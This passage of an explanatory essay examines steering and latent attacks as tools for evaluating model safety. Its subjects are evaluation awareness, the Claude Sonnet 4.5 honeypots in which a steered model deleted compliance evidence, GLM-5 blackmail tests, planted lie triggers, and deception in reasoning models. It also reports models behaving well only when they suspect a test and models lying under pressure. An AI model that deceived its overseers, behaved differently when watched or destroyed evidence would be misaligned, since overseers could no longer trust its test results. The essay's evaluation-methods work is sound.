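A latent attack can also miss a weakness because it perturbs the wrong representation. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed a safety-trained model's impression of the user, either by describing the user in the prompt or by steering activations. Manipulating the user's persona elicited more harmful content than direct attempts to control refusal did. With the persona in place, the model tended to interpret dangerous questions more charitably.

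A test that pushes activations only along a refusal direction may overestimate a model's safety. The model may keep refusing under that push and still answer a user who claims to be a nurse, because the claim changes how the model interprets the question rather than how willing it is to refuse. Anyone who can prompt the model can adopt a persona like this.

The same paper contains some support for latent testing. Steering bypassed the safety training more effectively than prompting did, and the geometry of a persona's steering vector was enough to predict how the persona would affect refusal. In that case the model's internals did help predict its behaviour, but the evaluators had to examine a direction that represented something users can change.

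### An experiment that could settle it

The first requirement is more independent models. An experimenter needs about 29 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Eight snapshots of one training run don't count as eight independent models, so the set should include several families and sizes, and the analysis should hold out one whole family at a time.

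The outcome should be a disposition, such as honesty. To test honesty, an evaluator could ask each model questions that it reliably gets right when nobody gives it a reason to lie, such as whether a pump passed its inspection according to a record in the prompt, and then measure how often the worst prompt makes it misreport the record. The evaluator would also want to include harmless questions, so that a model that refuses to discuss pumps at all doesn't count as honest.

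Two teams should run the attacks. The first would measure the smallest perturbation that makes each model fail, using optimised perturbations, steering vectors and random vectors at several layers, and report it in every unit readers might need. It would fix its method and submit its scores before the second team began. The second team would attack only with prompts, without seeing those scores, and put the same effort into every model. It should be free to use long conversations and invented personas, and should continue until further effort finds nothing worse.

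Even then, the second team's result is only a lower bound on the worst case. Some of the models should therefore contain a planted trigger that makes them lie and that only the people who trained them know about, so that their worst case is known exactly. If latent attacks expose the planted lies and a large prompt search does not, then latent attacks can find failures that prompts miss. Matching models without a trigger would show how often latent attacks raise false alarms.

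Some of the models tested should also have had latent adversarial training. These models are the most likely to score well under latent attack without being equally safe under prompts, or the reverse. A developer who knows that evaluators use latent attacks will have a reason to train this way.

The analysts would then test whether the latent scores improve on predictions from simpler measures. They would first predict the second team's results from a short prompt test, the model's size and its exam scores, then add the scores for random perturbations, and finally add the scores for optimised latent attacks. If the last step reduces the error on model families that were not used to fit the formula, the developer of a closed model can use a latent attack to estimate risks from prompts. If it helps only within a family, the attack is useful for comparing one release with the next. If random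 perturbations predict the results just as well, the developer can skip the optimisation.

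## Whether steering reveals a disposition or creates the behaviour

Even if latent attacks turn out to predict failures under prompts across many models, a single lie told under steering is hard to interpret. The vector may have removed something that was preventing the lie, in which case the unsteered model has some tendency to lie. Or it may have caused a lie the model would never have told otherwise. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in one practical use of steering, where they suppress a model's sense that it is being tested and see whether it then behaves worse.

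### Two explanations for the same result

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separated test prompts from deployment prompts and classified current safety tests as tests. Evaluation awareness is verbalised when the model mentions the test in its reasoning or reply, and unverbalised when it affects the model without appearing in the text. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass a safety evaluation but could still misbehave with real users.

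Let *t* be the probability that the model treats a prompt as a test. Then

P(lie) = *t* × P(lie | treats it as a test) + (1 − *t*) × P(lie | treats it as real)

An evaluator wants to know how often a model lies when it doesn't suspect a test, because real users will mostly send prompts that look real. Suppose the model never lies when it suspects a test, lies 20% of the time when it doesn't, and treats 99% of her prompts as tests. It will lie on only 0.2% of them, so she will probably see no lies in a set of 100 prompts. If a steering vector makes the model treat only 10% of the prompts as tests, the rate rises to 18%, close to the 20% she was looking for.

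Suppose a second model never lies in either case. The same vector lowers its *t* to 10% too, but it also makes the model more willing to go along with whatever the prompt suggests, so the steered model lies on 20% of the prompts it takes to be real. The evaluator again sees almost no lies before steering and 18% after it. She can't tell from these two percentages whether steering revealed a disposition, as in the first model, or created the behaviour, as in the second.

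### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the developer's report on its tests of a model released in September 2025, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Korznikov and colleagues used to find directions for recognisable concepts. Four of those ten had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and their labels include "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The other four of the 14 vectors each came from a single pair of prompts. For the vector called Testing vs. Conversation, one prompt describes the model as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as talking with a user. The researchers then inhibited each vector in turn, meaning that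 they steered the model away from it at every token.

The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model can do something unethical and apparently get away with it. Two other sets tested whether the model would sabotage research or commit financial crimes. "Misaligned" in the table means the model took the unethical action.

| Test | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, one vector inhibited |
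|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but the rate of misaligned actions rose for only some of them. Most of the rates were either zero or between 1% and 5%. The highest rate was still below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without any steering, and on over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

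In one honeypot, the model works as an assistant that has passed its company's proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. The unsteered model refused. With the Testing vs. Conversation vector inhibited, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unsteered reply hadn't mentioned a test, so Anthropic takes the change as suggestive evidence that unverbalised awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning aloud, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The researchers suggest that the vector may have pushed it to take every available action or degraded its reasoning, and in either case steering would have created the behaviour.

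The financial crimes result is weak evidence against the idea that the vectors push the model towards misconduct in general. The unsteered model rarely mentioned a test in those scenarios, so there was less test awareness to remove. A general push towards misconduct should still have produced some there, but the vectors produced none, though the scenarios may tempt this model less than the honeypots do.

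Some of the most useful evidence comes from 1,000 unsteered replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the four autoencoder features that had grown during training predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour. That earlier version also reacted more strongly to inhibition, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

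The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 longer conversations, in which another model played an auditor trying to draw out bad behaviour. Inhibiting either "Fake or suspicious content" or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. With "Fake or suspicious content" inhibited, a model managing a mine kept maximising production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. The increases came from passive compliance with harmful instructions, not from the model pursuing its own goals. This is equally consistent with the model no longer suspecting a trap and with steering having made it more compliant.

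Anthropic also points out that a model could produce these findings without scheming. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, a failure under steering shows that the model's good behaviour depends partly on a reminder, which real users wouldn't always supply.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic inhibited the same kind of vectors in Claude Opus 4.5, which reportedly made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, section 6.5.1 of the system card describes modest increases in some forms of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. According to a passage of the card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, inhibiting the Testing vs. Conversation vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though not above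 that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

By then, counting how often a model mentions a test had become a poor way to measure awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK's AISI. When the testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 brought up the test unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. Anthropic estimated unverbalised awareness in a blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to the passage in Ivanov's thread, the estimate was very high for the unsteered model.

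In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company added that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

Evidence from other developers' models is also mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite later work on open-weight reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse once it stops suspecting a test.

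### Models whose behaviour in use is known

Researchers can check whether steering works by trying it on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They first continued its pretraining on two sets of documents about the model itself. The first set stated that it writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The second stated that a certain cue always means that it is being tested. They then used expert iteration, in which a model learns from selected examples of its own output, to train it to write type hints in evaluations. The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluations than in deployment.

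We therefore know that a model that stops thinking it is being tested should write fewer type hints, and steering had that effect. The result is convincing partly because Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before the extra training. That model didn't have the habit, so the vector couldn't contain it and can hardly act on type hints directly.

But type hints are much simpler than honesty. Also, in deployment this model leaves out the type hints it was recently trained to write, so a vector that merely disrupted the new habit would appear to work. Steering in the opposite direction is a good check, because disruption shouldn't make the model write type hints in deployment.

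The second model with a known answer can be used to test whether evaluators can tell that awareness has gone. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated. Further training taught it to stop writing about tests in its reasoning. The symbol shows, for each reply, whether the model recognised a test. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU exam questions but 5% of replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%.

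They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None consistently beat chance. An evaluator therefore can't yet rely on such tools to confirm that steering has lowered *t*. She may see only that the model has stopped mentioning tests, which would also happen if the vector suppressed the mentions but not the suspicion. The result is limited because the researchers built all the tools on the model from before the extra training, which may have shifted the relevant activations.

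Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can also separate the two explanations. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B in a way that linked two behaviours, and steering it towards one then brought out the other. The same steering didn't bring out the second behaviour in the model without that training. Steering seems to have revealed something that training put there, although each condition had only ten questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is close to the opposite case. Its vectors are the difference between the activations of a narrowly fine-tuned model and its base model on identical prompts, and injecting them causes misalignment across many topics. This misalignment comes from the fine-tuning that made the vectors, so it isn't evidence that the base model was inclined to misbehave.

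### Vectors about bookshelves

In 2026 AISI's Model Transparency Team reran Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that gives an AI agent the chance to blackmail someone. The team steered at all layers at once, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The purposeful vectors came from pairs of sentences about evaluation and deployment. The comparison vectors came from pairs about unrelated things, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom".

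The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the evaluation vectors did. Steering the model towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering it towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many replies mentioning that it was being evaluated. The effects didn't always grow with steering strength. According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably detect real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more work before anyone relies on the results.

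The summary is second-hand, but the finding is plausible. A vector built from a single pair of sentences keeps every quirk of their wording, and adding it at every layer makes the total perturbation much larger. The bookshelf result shows that the sentences used to build a vector are a poor guide to what it will do. The vector that stopped the blackmail also made the model talk about being evaluated, so it may have acted through evaluation awareness even though its sentences were about books.

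In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming-related features. Someone who had tested only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming and evaluation awareness were specially connected.

Random directions aren't a reliable baseline either, as their effect on refusal showed. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered one measure of a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points at one dose and 7.8 at twice that dose. The purposeful vector still had a much larger effect, differing from the random one by 18 to 34 points. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual dose. The effect of random vectors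 evidently depends on the model, the behaviour and the dose, so an evaluator has to measure it each time.

### How many comparison vectors

An evaluator can use comparison vectors to estimate how often a vector with no special connection to testing would change behaviour as much as hers does. If her vector is nothing special, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among itself and *N* comparison vectors, so the chance that it has the largest effect is

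1 / (*N* + 1)

The chance that a single purposeful vector has the strongest effect by luck is 9% with ten comparison vectors, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. If a researcher tries *m* purposeful vectors and reports the strongest, the chance rises to *m* / (*m* + *N*), where *N* is the number of comparison vectors. With 14 purposeful vectors and ten comparisons, as in Anthropic's honeypot test, one of the purposeful vectors would have the strongest effect by luck 58% of the time. The researcher would need 266 comparison vectors to bring that down to 5%.

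Anthropic's result is stronger than this suggests, because several of its vectors caused misaligned actions and none of the ten random autoencoder features did. Suppose six of the 14 purposeful vectors caused such actions. If purposeful vectors were no more likely to do so than random features, the chance that all six effective vectors would be purposeful is about 2%. If only three were effective, the chance is 18%.

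The comparison vectors also have to match the purposeful ones in size and kind. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as its other autoencoder features, but the four vectors built from pairs of prompts had their own lengths. The random features are therefore not a matched comparison for Testing vs. Conversation, the vector that led to the deleted files. A better comparison would build vectors from many unrelated pairs of sentences and scale each vector to the same length at each layer.

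Each vector also needs to be tested on enough prompts. On the sabotage test, the increase for some vectors was one misaligned reply in 50. If steering had no effect and one misaligned reply occurred across the steered and unsteered sets, it would fall in the steered set half the time.

### Abilities, doses and independent vectors

Comparison vectors don't show whether the steered model is still working properly. To check this, the AISI team looked at GLM-5's scores on MATH, a set of maths problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts. It chose steering strengths ad hoc to maximise the observable effect without seriously degrading the model, and it notes that the field needs more systematic methods. Choosing strengths this way favours large effects unless the results come from fresh prompts. Even good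 benchmark scores don't prove that a steered model is working properly, because it may still do algebra while missing a consideration that would have stopped it from deleting a file.

A dose-response curve can help separate the two explanations. The first invented model lies on 20% of prompts it takes to be real, so its lying rate can't rise above 20% once it has stopped suspecting a test. In the second, the vector itself produces the lies, so the rate keeps rising with the dose. The table assumes that each unit of dose adds 10 percentage points to the second model's rate on prompts it takes to be real.

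| Dose | Chance that the model suspects a test | Lies, first model | Lies, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 40% |

At a dose of 2 the two models look the same. Measured curves will be messier, as the AISI team's were. The second column is also hard to measure, as the experiments with the § symbol showed. A plateau would still be good evidence that the vector had uncovered a stable disposition.

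The evaluator can also build several vectors for the same concept from different examples and check that they agree. The usual measure is their cosine, but noise lowers the cosine even when two vectors represent the same thing. If two noisy vectors have cosines of *c*₁ and *c*₂ with the true direction and their errors are independent, their expected cosine with each other is roughly

*c*₁ × *c*₂

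Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction will therefore agree at only about 0.64.

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much a vector can depend on the number of examples used to build it. The paper's vector represents a model hiding instructions from the user. In MiniMax-M2.5, vectors built from five pairs of examples had a median cosine of 0.79 with the vector built from all the pairs, rising to 0.98 with 40 pairs. In Qwen3-14B, five pairs already gave 0.94. Vectors built from one pair, as in the tests on Claude and GLM-5, are presumably less reliable. The researchers also compared the vectors for harmless and harmful concealment, using an estimate of the highest cosine that noise would allow. In both Qwen models the cosine reached that ceiling, so the two vectors were effectively the same. In MiniMax-M2.5 they were very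 similar but distinguishable.

Independent vectors should also have similar effects on behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on this check, because all 14 vectors reduced talk of tests but only some increased misconduct. Anthropic suggests that some features may relate to mentioning a test and others to recognising one. Some vectors may also mix test awareness with ethics, but Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts used to derive them don't refer to good or bad behaviour.

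Yet a vector can carry ethical associations even if none of the prompts used to build it mention ethics. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the grader made the model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards the human made it less so. In the blackmail scenario, however, steering towards the grader slightly improved behaviour. A commenter guessed that the model, a version of Qwen, had learned to associate the word "human" with acting honestly and ethically, so steering away from "human" also steered away from honesty and ethics. All vectors built from such prompts might share this flaw, in which case their results would agree but still be misleading.

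The format of the answers can mislead in a similar way. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, then changed which letter went with which judgement without changing the vectors. Average-difference steering mostly followed the original letter, not the judgement it had stood for. An evaluator who builds a vector from examples in which the lie is always option B may therefore be measuring how easily steering makes the model choose B. Relabelling the options, or asking for the answer in a sentence, would expose this.

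### When the model notices

All these checks assume that the model responds only to what the vector changes, not to the fact of being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this assumption in *Steering Awareness* by training seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. On concepts not used in the training, the best model detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models reported an injection when there hadn't been one. Before this training, the models rarely did better than chance, and the paper cites earlier tests in which Claude models detected injected vectors only unreliably.

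Detection should depend on how far the push goes relative to natural variation. With Σ as the covariance of natural activations, the strength of the signal is

α √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

for a vector *v* at dose α. This is the Mahalanobis length of the push, so the less natural a steered state is, the easier it should be to notice. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected almost nothing below a dose of 1 and over 90% of injections at a dose of 2.

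A model's ability to detect steering matters for tests that suppress evaluation awareness, because being steered is strong evidence of being tested. A vector may lower *t* by removing the model's other reasons for suspicion, but raise it again if the model notices the steering. A model that wanted to pass the test could then behave well whenever it noticed steering, and the evaluator would report no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves anyway, its ability to detect steering is not a reason to dismiss the result.

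For now, the worry that models will recognise steering as a sign of a test is mostly about future models. Models trained to detect steering could detect vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in their training, but almost none whose cosine with that direction was below 0.6. Detecting a vector also didn't help a model resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and towards complying with harmful requests, the steering succeeded more often on the trained models than on the originals. However, these steering experiments measured only whether models resisted a vector, not whether they recognised it as a sign of a test.

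Detection also makes it harder to choose comparison vectors. The trained Gemma model correctly ignored 94% of random noise vectors of the same size. If a model detects a purposeful vector but not the noise, the detection itself could cause a difference in behaviour. Comparison vectors built from unrelated sentences are a better match, because the model may detect them too.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by changing the prompt instead. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. The survey also found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. The evaluator could make the honeypot's task more plausible, remove those instructions and compare the results with those of the steered model. Changing the prompt involves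 no tampering for the model to detect, and it produces a state that users can also reach. If the model deletes the files in both versions of the test, the steering vector is unlikely to have created the behaviour on its own.

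## Honesty and rule-following as targets

Most of the latent attacks described so far tried to stop a model from refusing. Refusal is a convenient target because an evaluator can detect it from the reply alone, for example by checking whether it contains instructions for making a bomb. To call a reply a lie, the evaluator also has to know what the model believed when it wrote the reply, and the perturbation may have changed that belief.

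Suppose the prompt contains a record of a pump failing its inspection, and the perturbed model reports that the pump passed. The perturbation may have caused the model to misread the record, which would make the report a mistake. It may have made the word "passed" more likely regardless of the record. Or the model may have read the record correctly and misreported it, which is the only one of these cases that counts as a lie.

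Results about refusal may not carry over well to honesty. Noise alone can break refusal, because a damaged model tends to fall back on answering the question. To lie, a model has to represent the truth and say something else, and random damage seems more likely to destroy that representation than to leave it intact and reverse the answer. If so, random perturbations should produce many errors and few lies.

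### Asking for the belief again

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark because many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. MASK compares what a model says under pressure, for example when reporting a pump's test result to a manager who badly needs it to have passed, with what it says when asked neutrally. A model that wrongly believes the pump passed, and says so both times, is inaccurate but honest.

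To use this method in a latent attack, an evaluator has to ask the neutral question while the model is perturbed, with the same vector, layer and dose as in the pressured run, and compare the pressured statement with that answer. If she used neutral answers collected before the perturbation, she would count every error it causes as a lie.

In a hypothetical example, the model correctly answers 100 questions about inspection records before the attack. The counts below are invented results of asking both questions while the perturbation is in place.

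| Neutral answer under attack | Statement under pressure | Verdict | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (belief kept) | True | Honest | 50 |
| True (belief kept) | False | Lie | 18 |
| False (belief changed) | False | Honest error | 27 |
| False (belief changed) | True | Contradicts its belief, but accurate by accident | 5 |

An evaluator using the old beliefs would count 45 lies. With the new beliefs, 27 of those are errors. These errors would still harm anyone who relied on the reports, but they aren't evidence that the model is willing to deceive.

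The last row helps check for noise. If the perturbed model guessed at both questions independently, its guesses would spread evenly over the four rows. The five cases in the last row therefore suggest about 20 guesses, including five of the apparent lies, which leaves 13 other apparent lies. Asking the neutral question several times also helps, because a model that gives inconsistent answers has no settled belief to contradict. A model guessing between "yes" and "no" will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, but six times in a row only 3% of the time.

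A harder problem is that the perturbation might also make the model lie in answer to the neutral question. A vector that reversed every factual answer would put all 100 questions in the "honest error" row, and the evaluator would report no lies. She can instead give the model tasks that depend on the truth without asking for it directly. If the perturbed model says the pump passed but puts a replacement seal for it on the repair list, it has probably kept the correct belief. Any written reasoning the model produces can help in the same way.

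### Pushing models towards lies

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, came fairly close to a latent attack on honesty. They used QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and about 5,500 true or false statements about cities, companies, chemical elements and other subjects. The system prompt gave the model a statement and said the user didn't know it, and the user then asked a yes-or-no question about it. In one version, the prompt also threatened to delete the model if it told the truth. Under that threat, the model gave false answers at least 60% of the time in every category.

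Researchers built a steering vector at each layer from the difference between a model's activations on a threatening prompt and a neutral one. They added these vectors at layers 39 to 55 while the model answered a prompt that made no threat but said the model could always choose to lie or be honest. The model never gave a false answer without steering, but with steering 40% of its answers were false and 8% of its replies broke the required format.

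The transcripts are the best evidence that some of these answers were lies. In one, the prompt states that Nestlé does not have its headquarters in Mexico. The model recalls in its reasoning that the headquarters are in Switzerland, takes the offer of a choice as a hint that it should lie, and answers "Yes", contradicting what it had recalled. But it had concluded that the user wanted a lie, and a false answer given for that reason is closer to following an odd instruction than to deceiving someone. The prompt had already presented lying as an option, so the vector only had to make the model more likely to choose it.

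The 40% figure is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues checked answers against the dataset's labels, which can't distinguish lies from errors. On yes-or-no questions, a model that lied 40% of the time and a model that guessed 80% of the time would both answer about 40% of them falsely. In some transcripts, the model reached the honest answer in its reasoning but still gave a false final reply. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that steering can make written reasoning misleading, but a model too disrupted to carry its conclusion into its answer would produce the same kind of transcript. Asking the questions neutrally under the same steering would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

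The perturbation was also large. Each vector had length 1 and was scaled by 15, so the model received 15 units at each of 17 layers, or up to 255 units in total if later layers corrected none of it. The strength of 15 was chosen by experiment because it worked well, so it is not the smallest that would have worked.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. She calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" but doesn't claim that the second version still knows the right answer. Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, within the first few layers in four of the five models. However, steering along the direction that separated them gave no reliable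 evidence that this direction caused the wrong answers, and steering strongly enough to change behaviour also disrupted the model's fluency.

This may be partly because the direction had little to do with dishonesty. It did barely better than chance on reworded versions of the same questions. Zolfaghari also found that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data, although she could largely separate that trace from the honesty-related signal. A probe that reads truth from activations could therefore be an unreliable substitute for asking the model what it believes.

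An evaluator who checks a latent attack on a model known to be dishonest should use one that answers correctly when asked neutrally and falsely under pressure. A model that learned wrong answers may just be mistaken, and if it is, she will tune her attack to produce errors rather than lies.

### When in the reasoning a model commits

A reasoning model can still end up either honest or deceptive until late in its reasoning, so how large a perturbation must be to change the outcome may depend on when the evaluator applies it. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when four reasoning models became committed to deceiving. They placed the models in five situations where deception is advantageous but no prompt asks for it, such as selling a used car with hidden defects, bluffing in a card game, or advising an investor while earning commission. They cut the reasoning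 off after a chosen sentence, had the model write 50 new continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment juncture if it alone raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points.

Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces contained such a sentence, which appeared on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. People who read only the text before that sentence mostly couldn't tell what the model would do, and 26% of the majority verdicts predicted deception. That share was 79% when the text included the sentence.

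Suppose that, before any latent attack, 2% of continuations sampled from the start of the reasoning end in a lie, and 20% of those sampled just before the model commits do too. In log-odds, the honest outcome leads by 3.9 at the start and by 1.4 at the later point. If each unit of perturbation lowers the lead by 0.5, as in the valve example, the attack needs 7.8 units at the start but only 2.8 later to make a lie as likely as honesty. Perturbing only the prompt could therefore make the model look nearly three times as robust as perturbing it just before it commits.

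Merrill and Srivastava tried to reduce deception rather than cause it. In one model, steering towards honesty for 50 tokens just before the point of commitment reduced the share of deceptive continuations from 63.0% to 51.9%. They also found small sets of attention heads, under 10% of each model's total, that affected the commitment sentence. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 46% to 75% less probable in the card game. Intervening on the same heads in the other four situations made it 31% to 77% less probable. Random sets of heads had much smaller effects.

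The labels come from the state of the game, not from what the model believed, so an honest mistake can be labeled deceptive. In one of the five situations, a guide who sees a whole maze directs an explorer who doesn't, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide is bad at mazes.

### Pushing models towards honesty

The clearest effects so far come from steering models toward honesty. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Replies that left out the mistake counted as dishonest. The researchers fitted a classifier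 to the activations from the two sets of replies, which gave them a steering direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

Adding the same vector to every token made the model more honest but damaged its other abilities, so they also tried two methods that move only the tokens on the dishonest side. One moves each of these tokens to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects the token across the boundary. If *p* is the token's position along the honesty direction and *m* is the boundary, it adds a push of

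2α(*m* − *p*)

where α is the dose. With the boundary at 0 and a dose of 1, a token at −6 moves 12 units, a token at −1 moves 2, and a token at +3 stays where it is.

On MASK, the target method raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. The score is the share of replies that aren't lies, which includes replies that evade the question, so some of the gain could come from evasion.

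The target method, which produced the higher figure, also made Llama do worse on general tests. Llama's activations on ordinary questions often lie close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method moves them a long way unnecessarily. The mirror method barely moves activations near the boundary and preserved general abilities much better. A less capable model might lie less only because it handles an elaborate prompt asking for a lie badly, so 75.5% is the safer estimate of what honesty steering achieved.

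Steering can also raise the honesty score by changing what the model believes. If steering made the model believe that a pump had passed a test it actually failed, the model's neutral answer and its pressured statement would agree, and MASK would score the pair as honest. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on the neutral questions next to the honesty score, with steering on for both.

Herbster and colleagues used the same vector in three other settings, including the game *Among Us*, in which impostors have to lie to the other players, called crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method, though the win rate would also rise if steering made the impostors play badly. In AuditBench, developers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, and an investigating program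 tries to identify the behaviour. The investigator succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with the steering methods, against about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. Because the developers know which behaviour they trained in, this is good evidence that steering can bring out something already in the model.

The last setting was a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Its MASK score had dropped from 56.3% to 46.2%, and a vector built from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the target method. If an honesty direction generally survives fine-tuning like this, evaluators could build a vector from a release they trust and use it, with the sign reversed, to attack the next release.

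### Why the restoring dose isn't the breaking dose

These results are not a direct measure of robustness. Herbster and colleagues chose their doses on a model that had instructions to deflect, whereas a latent attack starts from a model that is answering honestly. Even if a modest push restores honesty in a model that is lying, it may take a larger one to break honesty in a model that isn't.

As in the valve example, the push needed to break honesty depends on how far the honest answer leads the lie on an ordinary prompt. The push needed to restore honesty depends on how far the honest answer trails the lie under pressure. Two models can therefore need the same push to restore honesty but very different pushes to break it. In the invented numbers below, each unit of push changes the lead by 0.5.

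| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer's lead, ordinary prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Honest answer's lead, under pressure | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Push that restores honesty | 3 units | 3 units |
| Push that breaks honesty | 8 units | 2 units |

The published doses aren't the smallest pushes that restore honesty either. Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that maximised honesty while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as an honest baseline. The mirror method has no single dose to report, since the push varies from token to token. It would do nothing to a model whose activations are all on the honest side, so it can't measure how far such a model is from lying.

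Wang and colleagues steered the same model towards and away from honesty in role-play scenarios, such as one where a prison guard who smuggles contraband has to answer questions about it. Another model scored each reply from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The average was 0.70 without steering, 0.59 with steering at strength 16 towards honesty, and 0.83 at the same strength away from it. The two shifts are about the same size, but the model was already mostly deceptive without steering, and it scored 0.53 even when the prompt told it to be honest. The experiment therefore shows that steering can make a dishonest model more dishonest, but not how hard it is to make an honest model lie, which is what a latent attack is meant to test.

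### Cheating under emotion vectors

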